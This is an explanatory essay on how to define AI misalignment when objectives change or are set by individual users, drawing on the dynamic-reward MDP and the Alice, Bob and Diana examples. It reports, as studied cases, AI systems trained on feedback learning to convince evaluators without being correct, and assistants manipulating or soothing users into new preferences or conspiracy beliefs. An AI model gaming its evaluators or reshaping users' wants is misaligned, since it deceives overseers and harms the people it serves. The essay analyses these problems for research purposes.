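# Defining Misalignment When Objectives Change or Are Set by Individual Users

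## The standard definition of misalignment and what it assumes

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces this concern, which is older than the field, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

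Wiener's remark assumes that someone has a purpose before the machine runs, that there is only one purpose, and that it will still be the right one later. These assumptions are reasonable for a chess program, but less obviously so for an assistant that serves millions of people, keeps notes on each of them and talks to them every day. Those people want different things and change their minds, perhaps partly because of the assistant. Anyone who calls such a system misaligned has to specify the *target*, which is the objective against which they judge its behaviour.

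### Reward functions, policies and training objectives

Researchers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. The model has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step, standing for how good that step is. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of the sum

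R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

with one term for every step up to some last one. The same R appears in every term.

Training adjusts the system's parameters little by little until its policy scores well on a quantity called the training objective. In a video game, this can be the points. Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for a good conversation, so chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare answers, fit a model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and train the chatbot to score well on that model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot's training objective is then an estimate of what certain people preferred when they were asked.

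### Outer and inner alignment

This process can go wrong in two places, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave them the names still used today in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective, which they call the base objective, and the programmers' intended goal. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained system pursues, which they call the mesa-objective ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta").

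The original definition of inner alignment applies only to a trained system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because its designer did the optimising and the cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Many later writers drop the requirement that the system be an optimiser and use "inner alignment" for the match between the training objective and whatever goal a system has learned, however the system represents it.

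The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of each failure. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. This is an outer failure because the designers wanted correct answers but the training objective rewarded approval. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is an inner failure because the reward function was the intended one, but the agent learned the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" earned identical rewards on every training level, so training could not distinguish between them.

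### Intent alignment

The main alternative definition does not refer to the training process. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI as intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. Under this definition, an AI that is not trying to do that is misaligned.

This definition concerns motive, so an aligned assistant can still make mistakes. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges, Christiano would still call it aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wanted. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also try to ask for clarification when the user would want it to, for instance by weighing how much the choice of fruit matters against how annoying the question would be.

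This definition seems to handle a changing target better than the outer and inner pair does, because "what you want" refers to whatever the person turns out to want, and nobody has to write that down in advance. But the phrase does not specify a time. If a person wants one thing in the spring and another in the autumn, the system has two targets, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between them. Christiano has conceded that "what the person wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

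It is also not settled whose wants count. Christiano means those of the person operating the system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead uses the developers' intent, and says misalignment occurs when a system knowingly causes harm against it. "Knowingly" is a technical term here, meaning that the reason for the harm must be present in the system or its training process. If a chatbot has no information that a user is at a funeral and jokes about death, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers more broadly to the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), current definitions share the idea of goals or behaviours that are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective,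 but this does not specify which humans.

### What these definitions assume or leave open

These definitions all work well if there is a single target that exists before the system does, stays the same, and cannot be changed by the system. None of these four assumptions is safe to make about a personal assistant.

The standard definition assumes that there is something the designers or users wanted, which the training objective can match or fail to match. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard the survival rate and turned against it when they heard the mortality rate, although the probabilities were the same. People's preferences also differ depending on whether the experimenter asks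 them to choose between options, rate them or price them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that a person has a single "true reward function", and add that even if one exists, no known method would recover it. They instead define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would extract from that person in their current state of mind.

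If nobody states the target beforehand, people can also make it up afterwards, because almost any bad outcome can be described as "unintended" once it has happened. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later severely harmed society, a judge who goes by consequences would have to declare the system misaligned in retrospect, and it is unclear how many years the judge should wait before ruling. Großmann proposes fixing the target before looking at the outcome. The proposal comes from negligence law, where courts ask what a person could have known when they acted.

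The phrase "the intended goal of the programmers" implies that there is only one target. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, observe that an assistant with memory can keep adjusting its model of a particular user, so alignment may become personal and never be finished. Even a single user's aims can conflict at any given time, since they include what Kanwal and Tran distinguish as passing wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and general values.

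The sum of rewards above assumes that the target stays fixed, since the same R evaluates every step. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing alignment techniques also model human preferences with a single static reward function. Hubinger and colleagues note that once training is finished, the system's actions depend on what it learned and no longer on the training objective. So if the target changes, a system with perfect outer and inner alignment on the day training ends could be doing the wrong thing a year later, even though the system itself has not changed. It is not obvious whether that failure should be called outer or inner misalignment.

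AI systems can also influence the people whose preferences they are meant to satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another study in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Most people would be pleased about the second result, so influence is not always a fault. But if a system can move the target, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*, then hitting the target is no longer good evidence of alignment. Kanwal and Tran argue that a definition based on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

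### Alice and her assistant

A short story from Carroll and colleagues illustrates most of these difficulties. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and help her order fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier instructions or her new ones?

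Now suppose the developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so training favours soothing. The assistant ignores her original wish and supports her in a routine of unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Alice endorses what happened by the end, but at the beginning she might well have been horrified by the prospect and called it manipulation.

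It is hard to show that this assistant is misaligned under the standard definitions. If the developers intended Alice to be satisfied, the training objective matches their intention and outer alignment holds. Inner alignment also holds, because the assistant pursues her satisfaction, as it was trained to do. Whether intent alignment holds depends on whether we consider what Alice wanted at first or what she wants now, since the assistant is trying to do only the latter. The developers may have intended the wrong thing, but showing this would require a target other than their intention.

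With small changes the story separates four situations that the phrase "changing objectives" tends to run together.

*The person changes.* In this case, Alice changes her request without any soothing from the assistant, because she has recovered or is tired of the diet. The assistant is working properly, but it now has to be decided whether it should follow her new request. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers following a person's latest preferences, some earlier ones, or a combination, and argues that the choice depends on why they differ. The study tracked people's moral judgments over several sessions, and some participants took fewer features of each scenario into account as time went on. They may have reached a considered new view, or they may have stopped thinking about all the information in front of them, in which case there is an argument for sticking with their earlier answers.

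*Each user sets a different goal.* Suppose Alice's neighbour Ben uses the same assistant and wants it to order burgers without comment. If the assistant refuses all fast food, it serves Alice's first request and fails Ben at the same time, without either of them changing their mind. Whether the assistant is misaligned therefore depends on which user we mean.

*The system changes the person.* This is the version of the story in which the assistant soothes Alice. Her request for fast food can be word for word what it would have been had she changed by herself, and just as sincere, so inspecting the request cannot show whether the assistant changed her. That depends on how she came to make it. Influence has to be measured against a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use the way her preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

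*The system's own goal changes.* Alice never withdraws her original instruction and still wants the assistant to refuse. It does so for months, then starts completing whatever food order is quickest, without any new instruction. Of the four situations, this is the one most people would call misalignment without further argument, because the system's goal changed while Alice's stayed the same.

An outside observer would have trouble telling whether Alice changed on her own, the assistant changed her, or the assistant's goal drifted. In each case, a list of deliveries would show that the assistant used to refuse fast food and now orders it. More than one of these changes can also happen at once. For example, an assistant whose goal has drifted towards easy orders may start to soothe Alice because she then places more of them.

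### What a usable definition has to state

A definition that can handle Alice's case has to specify *whose evaluation* counts, such as hers, the developer's or some wider group's. It also has to specify *at what moment*, since the same person can evaluate the same conduct in opposite ways before and after. The person and the moment together form the standpoint for judging the system. The definition also needs to say what the judge *compares the result with*, such as Alice's life without any assistant or with one that kept refusing. Finally, it has to say *which influence is allowed*, because an assistant that talks to someone every day will influence them somewhat, and Alice did ask for help changing her habits.

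Whether the soothing assistant counts as misaligned depends on these answers. It is misaligned if the judge uses Alice's own evaluation on the day of her first request, compares the outcome with the diet she would have kept to without the assistant, and rules out influence that works by dulling her concerns. The same conduct is aligned if the judge uses her evaluation at the end of the story and allows any influence that she later endorses. If Alice would have given up the diet within a week without the assistant, the comparison no longer shows that the soothing changed what she ate, although the judge may still object to the soothing itself. Since each of these choices can reverse or weaken the finding, Großmann's rule about fixing the target in advance has to extend to all of them. Otherwise, a judge who picks the moment or the comparison after seeing how Alice turned out can reach whichever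 verdict they like.

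## Writing down a target that can change

An ordinary Markov decision process uses the same reward function R at every step, so it cannot represent that Alice would score the same burger one way in January and another in June. A target that can change needs a reward function with a label for the state of mind its scores come from. Carroll and colleagues add that label in a model they call the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP.

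### The parts of the model

Let S be the set of states in the ordinary model, A the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) the probability of each next state, and H the number of steps, called the horizon. The DR-MDP keeps S and A, adds a set Θ (capital theta) and changes T and the reward function:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything in the person that affects how they evaluate outcomes at a given time, such as preferences, beliefs and mood.
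- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the next state of the person, so an action can change either or both.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

In Alice's case, s might record what is in her fridge and whether an order is on its way, while θ is either "worried about her health" or "soothed". Encouraging her to cook mostly affects s, whereas soothing her affects θ. The reward function for "worried about her health" gives a fast-food delivery a low score, and the one for "soothed" gives the same delivery a high score.

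Each R_θ applies to every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. Alice can therefore evaluate, while worried, a delivery that would arrive when she is no longer worried. Otherwise, the model could not represent her horror at the thought of ending up content with a bad diet.

Carroll and colleagues restrict Θ to cognitive states that some policy could bring about. This excludes the wiser, better-informed person Alice might like to become but never will. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function in the family and how each action changes the person's cognitive state. No designer knows all this about anyone, but the assumption helps their argument because any difficulty that remains can't be due to ignorance of what the person thinks.

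### When no policy is best by every reward function

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E[ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H) ]

where E stands for the expected value. One cognitive state scores the whole course of events, even the parts the person spends in other states. If some policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ, the designer can simply use it. If there is no such policy, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*.

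A reward function can change without making the case ambiguous. Suppose Alice's mood affects how much she enjoys her evening walk, but she would want the assistant to do the same thing in every mood. Her reward function changes with her mood, but the designer does not have to choose which version the assistant should follow, because they all call for the same behavior.

Bob's case is different. At each step, an AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy content. The content puts him in an influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state he wants it always, even for times when he has stopped being one. The scores per step are:

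| Who scores the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system shows the content on k of the H steps. Natural Bob's total is 10(H − k) − 100k, which equals 10H − 110k. Influenced Bob's total is −100(H − k) + 100k, which equals 200k − 100H. Natural Bob's total is highest when k is 0 and influenced Bob's when k is H, so no policy is best for both. A compromise does not help much either, since showing the content on five of ten steps gives natural Bob −450 instead of a possible 100, and influenced Bob 0 instead of a possible 1,000.

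Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the numbers they chose, which they defend as plausible results of asking Bob in each state. But any numbers would produce it, as long as natural Bob ranks doing nothing higher and influenced Bob ranks it lower. The sizes matter only when someone adds one Bob's scores to the other's, which assumes that the two use the same scale. That assumption is about as contentious as comparing the happiness of two different people. Natural Bob couldn't settle the matter by reporting a dislike large enough to outweigh any amount of later enjoyment, because influenced Bob could raise his own figure in response, and so on without limit.

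### Choosing a utility for whole trajectories

To resolve an ambiguous case, the designer has to specify how the different reward functions count. Carroll and colleagues write this choice as a utility function U(ξ), where ξ (xi) is a trajectory, the complete record of states, cognitive states and actions from the first step to the last. U gives each trajectory one number, and the optimal policy maximises the expected value of U.

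U is then the target. A designer might let either natural Bob or the Bob who exists at the end score the whole trajectory, and these two choices lead to opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The chosen rule also determines which influence on Bob is good, even if the designer never thought about influence. If the final Bob does all the scoring, for example, the best plan includes turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

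### Putting the cognitive state into the state

Someone used to ordinary Markov decision processes may find this unnecessary, and would treat Alice's worries or Bob's beliefs as part of the state by using the pair (s, θ). Designers already do this with the weather. Whether a person wants an umbrella depends on whether it is raining, so the designer includes the weather in the state and keeps one reward function.

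Carroll and colleagues reply that this proposal can be read in two ways. With θ in the state, the reward for a step is R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁). On the step that converts Bob, θₜ is his natural state and θₜ₊₁ is his influenced state. The step's reward is −100 or 100 depending on which of the two is used to evaluate it, but the reward function has to return one number.

On one reading, that number comes from θₜ, so each moment counts as the person evaluates it at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this choice of U real-time reward, and it ignores θₜ₊₁ for no stated reason. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy content every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30, so a designer who meant only to simplify the notation ends up with a system that converts Bob to conspiracy theories.

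On the other reading, putting θ in the state leaves open how to score the step. The designer still has to decide this, but with a less suitable notation, because it was designed for rewards that stay the same. It has no separate symbol for what natural Bob thinks of a situation in which he is happily influenced. The comparison with the weather also fails here because, unlike the weather, worried Alice has a view on what should happen once she has stopped worrying.

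### The reduction theorem

The objector is right, however, that for any DR-MDP and any choice of U, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with exactly the same optimal policies. Carroll and colleagues prove this.

The proof constructs the new model by making the state at each step the entire history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ). Each transition adds the latest action, state and cognitive state to that history, with the same probabilities as in the original model. The reward is zero until the last step, when the system receives U(ξ) for the completed trajectory. Every trajectory therefore earns the same total reward in both models, and any given policy produces it with the same probability, so each policy has the same expected value in both models and the best policies are the same.

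Designers can therefore always rewrite a changing reward as a fixed one once they have chosen U, but the theorem doesn't help them choose it. A company that trains its assistant on a single fixed reward function has still taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on which of the user's states of mind count.

The construction can also require a lot of memory. Bob's system has two actions at each step, so there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and more than a billion after thirty. Some choices of U require much less memory, such as real-time reward, which needs only the current θ. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other choices don't require the full history.

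There is reason to think that some memory is often necessary. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, but each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day of delay. Adding up the two objectives gives:

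| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans. To carry out the best plan, it would have to remember that it has already played. Pitis proves more generally that if two objectives discount the future at different rates, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine them while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences today about what happens tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Adding one parameter to the state for each objective solves the problem, and adds much less to the state than storing the whole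 history would.

The agent's two objectives are the same every day, but an observer who watched it postpone work every morning could easily conclude that its preferences kept changing.

### Same mathematics, different judgements

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that a designer cannot avoid the choice of U by finding a general rule that always gives the right answer. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the nudges even at times when she will be tired and won't want them.

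This table and its transitions are the same as Bob's, with different labels. Yet many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should get Diana off the couch. If both judgements are correct, then the right standard is the person's starting state in Bob's case and the state the system brings about in Diana's. A rule that uses only the numbers and the transitions must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues call this *unidentifiability*, because nobody can identify the correct behaviour from the mathematical structure alone.

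They assume the opposite judgements for the sake of argument, but their own verdicts are less clear-cut. They rate leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since she may have every right not to be bothered. A reader who thinks the trainer should accept a refusal will judge both cases the same way and may not be persuaded. But the argument needs only one pair of cases that have the same structure and get different verdicts, and other examples are easy to find, such as a child who dreads swimming lessons until he can swim.

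The result is also narrower than it may sound, because U can be any function of the trajectory. A designer who knows which cognitive states are Bob's and which are Diana's can write a U that favours natural Bob and energised Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works for toy examples. They worry about systems like a social media feed, where every choice of content may push people towards or away from some hobby, travel interest or political party. The designer can't write a separate verdict for each case and has to rely on a general rule.

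Much of the problem comes from what the model leaves out. The table of scores does not record whether Bob changed by coming to believe false things, or whether Diana signed up for the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. R_θ(s, a, s′) also cannot score the change from one cognitive state to another, so Bob can give conspiracy content a low score but cannot separately object to being turned into a different sort of person. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future versions let reward functions score such changes directly.

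Kanwal and Tran build a richer model in direct response to the DR-MDP. They track the person's beliefs b separately from the preferences θ, which they divide into layers, from passing wants to general values. They also distinguish the action a that the system's policy chooses from the interaction structure m, which is how designers and institutions have set up the system to present information and ask questions.

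In a model like this, Bob and Diana no longer look the same, because Bob's beliefs become less accurate and Diana's need not. Tired Diana may also want both to be left alone this evening and to be fit this year. If so, the argument for nudging her can appeal to something she already wants and doesn't have to rely on what she will think afterwards. The DR-MDP represents both wishes with the single number −100.

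So the two cases have identical mathematics largely because the model is simple. The extra detail doesn't settle how to treat them, because someone still has to decide that a preference loses authority when false beliefs produced it, or that a yearly goal matters more than reluctance on a particular evening. Kanwal and Tran concede that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. A system also can't observe the additional variables directly. It has to infer a person's beliefs and layers of preference from what the person says and does, and it may well reach the same estimates for two cases that people would judge differently.

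### Changes of belief, hunger and mood

Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever a learning method extracts, so anything the method cannot separate from preferences will look like a change of reward. Existing methods separate very little from preferences, and may infer that people who click on clickbait want it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. If Alice turns down a second breakfast because she has just eaten the first, a crude method will record a new dislike of breakfast.

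The paper says it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward, and it raises similar doubts about hunger. Its model still leaves open whether such factors belong in the reward function, because excluding them requires a way to tell them apart from preferences, which the paper describes as likely to remain very hard.

The difference matters for deciding whether the target has moved. Suppose Alice is allergic to peanuts and stops ordering from a restaurant when she learns that it fries in peanut oil. Her preference between restaurants has changed, but the more basic preference it depended on has not. An assistant that serves the basic preference needs to learn the new fact, but its target stays the same. Information can also change basic preferences. Someone who loved parties may lose all interest in them after hearing of a death, even though none of their earlier preferences,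 combined with the news, gives them a reason to stay at home. An observer therefore cannot tell which kind of change has occurred just by checking whether the person learned something first.

A system can easily mistake a user's learning for a change in the user's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers users who have a fixed reward function but are still discovering what it is, such as someone working out which films they like. The system sees only the user's choices, which shift as the user learns. If it treated each shift as a change of taste, it would keep changing its target even though the user's reward function had stayed the same.

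The opposite mistake is to treat a belief as if it were a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions usually mix what people want for its own sake with what they want because they think it will get them something else. Alice may rate salads highly because she believes they will lower her blood pressure. If the system learns that salads are good in themselves, it will keep serving them even if they don't lower her blood pressure. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example in which even a slight mixture of this kind makes a system that optimises the learned reward perform badly on the true reward.

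Tracking beliefs separately, as Kanwal and Tran do, would help with both mistakes, but someone must then decide how U should account for those beliefs. If U rewards Alice's satisfaction and her satisfaction depends on what she believes, the system can raise U by deceiving her. Carroll and colleagues suggest a U that scores each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That requires someone to judge which beliefs are correct. Kanwal and Tran apply their own rule about beliefs only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and they recommend caution even with factual errors when the evidence is weak.

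If Bob would lose interest in conspiracy content on learning that the theories were false, then he never had a second reward function, and scoring everything by his corrected beliefs removes the ambiguity. If he has come to enjoy the material and the company of other believers whether or not the theories are true, the two Bobs will still disagree after his beliefs are corrected.

### Whether a person has one true reward function

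The ambiguity would also disappear if there were a single true reward function behind both of Bob's tables. By the reduction theorem, a reward function that may depend on the whole history can represent any overall verdict on how Bob's life should go, so asking whether he has a true one amounts to asking whether there is a correct U for him. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is. They cite philosophers who reached similar conclusions about changing selves, and their own finding that each of the eight rules they compared goes wrong somewhere. That finding is some evidence, but not very strong, since the correct U might be more complicated than any of the eight.

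Suppose that a true reward function does exist. Carroll and colleagues see two ways of finding it, and expect neither to work.

A learning method could try to recover what people truly want from ordinary, inconsistent feedback, but it would need an accurate account of how their answers depart from what they want. The most common account, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes as the difference between the options grows. Systematic errors do not fit this pattern, so the weak chess player appears to want to lose. The method could try to learn people's biases along with their rewards, but Carroll and colleagues cite earlier results showing that this is impossible in general. For example, a person who eats a doughnut after saying they would not may have poor self-control, or may like doughnuts more than they admit.

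Alternatively, one could ask the person under ideal conditions, when they were fully informed, impartial and calm. Philosophers have proposed such standards for decades, and in 1952 Roderick Firth required the ideal judge to be omniscient. Nobody will ever be omniscient, so nobody could answer the questions under that standard.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether a reward function can capture even one person's values. It argues that learning a reward function makes sense only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their different values on a common scale. If so, the DR-MDP also assumes too much about people, because each R_θ gives every step a single number. Natural Bob may have no fixed rate for trading amusement against truth. Ambiguity could then arise even before his cognitive state changes.

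Two papers from 2026 assume, in different ways, that there is something beyond the person's changing evaluations. Kanwal and Tran posit R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory τ, which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Nobody can observe R* directly, so the system works with an estimate. In the terms of the DR-MDP, R* is a choice of U. Positing R* means that an estimate can be wrong, which is an advantage over taking each R_θ at face value. But it leaves open how to weigh flourishing against satisfaction when the two differ, as they do for Bob as a contented conspiracy theorist.

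Tomašev and colleagues judge a user's values by a standard outside the user. They represent the user's values as a point V in a space of possible values, and the values best suited to current social conditions as another point E, which moves as conditions change. The benefit that users get directly from their own values is exp(−β‖V − E‖²), which is 1 when V equals E and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant β. The DR-MDP has no counterpart to E. If Alice and her assistant agree perfectly while both lose touch with the world around them, there may be no penalty under any reward function in the DR-MDP, but the benefit in Tomašev and colleagues' model falls.

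But E measures how well a set of values works in a given society, not whether the person should hold them. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claims for it and note that resisting social processes is sometimes morally necessary. A dissident in a repressive state would score badly in their model, but few people would think her assistant should change her mind for that reason.

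## Choosing which moment's preferences to judge by

The simplest way to choose U for Bob is to name one of his cognitive states for each step, let that state's reward function score the step, and add up the scores. Four of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare do only this. (The rest also limit how far ahead the system plans, or compare its effects with those of doing nothing.) The four sums run over all steps t from 0 to H − 1:

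- *Real-time reward* adds up R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The person scores each step in the state they are in when it happens.
- *Final reward* adds up R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The person who exists at the end scores every step.
- *Initial reward* adds up R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The person who exists at the start scores every step.
- *Privileged reward* adds up R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The designer picks one cognitive state θ*, and that state scores every step, whether or not the person is ever in it.

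Natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, and influenced Bob scores them at −100 and 100. Over three steps, this gives:

| Standpoint | Never show the content | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time (Bob starts out natural) | 30 | 100 |
| Final (Bob starts out natural) | 30 | 300 |
| Initial, if Bob starts out natural | 30 | −300 |
| Initial, if Bob starts out influenced | −300 | 300 |
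| Privileged, if θ* is natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged, if θ* is influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |

### Real-time reward

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using real-time reward, because they maximise clicks and other engagement over time, and people click according to their state of mind when they click. A chatbot would do the same if its developer asked users to rate each reply as it arrived and trained the chatbot to get high ratings over whole conversations.

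Under real-time reward, the system converts Bob only if there are enough steps for converting him to earn more than leaving him alone. Over two steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so it converts him. Over n steps, they are 100(n − 2) and 10n.

A stronger objection from natural Bob would only increase the number of steps the system must plan for before converting him scores higher overall. If he scored the content at −10,000 instead of −100, that number would be 113, which is less than four months at one step a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the average score per step after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, then every best plan over a long enough period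 includes the change.

A supporter of real-time reward can accept this result. If the numbers are right, Bob has one bad day and then many good ones, so perhaps the system should convert him. This defence assumes that the value of a period of life is the sum of the values of its moments, a view the philosopher James Griffin criticised in 1986 as the "totting-up" model. It also assumes that a point on natural Bob's scale is worth as much as a point on influenced Bob's.

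The assumption about scales causes problems even when the person's preferences never conflict. Suppose a man scores honest feedback at 2 and flattery at 1 when he is gloomy, and at 100 and 99 when he is cheerful. Honesty leaves him gloomy and flattery cheers him up. He prefers honesty in both moods, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. But if he starts out gloomy, three honest answers score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while three flattering ones score 1 + 99 + 99 = 199. As Carroll and colleagues note, maximizing real-time reward can rule out a policy that is best by all of the person's reward functions.

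### Final reward

Final reward is appealing because people often work out what they wanted only afterwards. For example, a student may be grateful for a course she resented while taking it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because raters compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, by which time the answers have already influenced them. Flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out awkward information can all improve the rating. The resemblance is loose because the raters are usually not the people who will use the chatbot. The training directly rewards influence on raters, and it encourages influence on users only so far as the same methods work on them.

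Under final reward, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing, even over a single step. Showing him the content scores 100, because the Bob who exists afterwards is influenced, while doing nothing scores 10. Natural Bob's −100 is not part of the comparison, so changing it to −1,000,000 would make no difference. Carroll and colleagues call this a carte blanche for influence.

People reason similarly when they go for a run because they expect to be glad they did. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended a related test, under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off.

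Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that such reasoning is invalid. In his example, Deborah wants a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and will not wish she had had a different one. She can therefore correctly predict that she will be glad of her choice, yet almost everyone would say she should wait. Pettigrew explains that she would value the other child just as highly if she waited, so her later selves give her no reason to prefer either option, and her present preference for a healthy child decides the matter.

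Bob would also be glad whatever happened. If influenced, he values the conspiracy content at 100 and being left alone at −100. If not, he values being left alone at 10 and the content at −100. Maximizing final reward means comparing the 100 with the 10, so the system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist because he would then rate his outcome higher.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will regret either choice, preferring to be single if they marry and married if they stay single. One of his main conclusions is that the choice should not depend on what the person would think of a life they did not end up living. They should therefore compare how they would view marriage if married with how they would view being single if single. Final reward makes the same comparison, which seems sensible for a couple deciding whether to marry. Carroll and colleagues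 object that this approach trusts the assessments of future selves, which is questionable when the system may have shaped those assessments to suit itself.

### Initial reward and lock-in

One possible way to address a system's influence on later preferences is to ignore those preferences. Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from making Bob easier to please, because only his first reward function counts.

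A developer uses something like initial reward if it learns what a user wants, fixes those preferences in a reward model, and then trains a chatbot to score well on that model over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for a user named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer asks him. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them.

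The result for Bob depends on his state when the system starts. If he is in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it shows him the content at every step. In the second case, the system is maximising the scores he gives as a conspiracy theorist, so if he later returned to his natural state by chance and wanted the content to stop, it would show him more to turn him back.

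This is *lock-in*. Writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill have used "value lock-in" for whole societies that get stuck with one set of values because of advanced AI. Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person whom a system unnaturally keeps in one cognitive state while they interact. Relearning Bob's preferences every month would not necessarily free him, because if the system keeps influencing him, he'll ask for more conspiracy content at every review.

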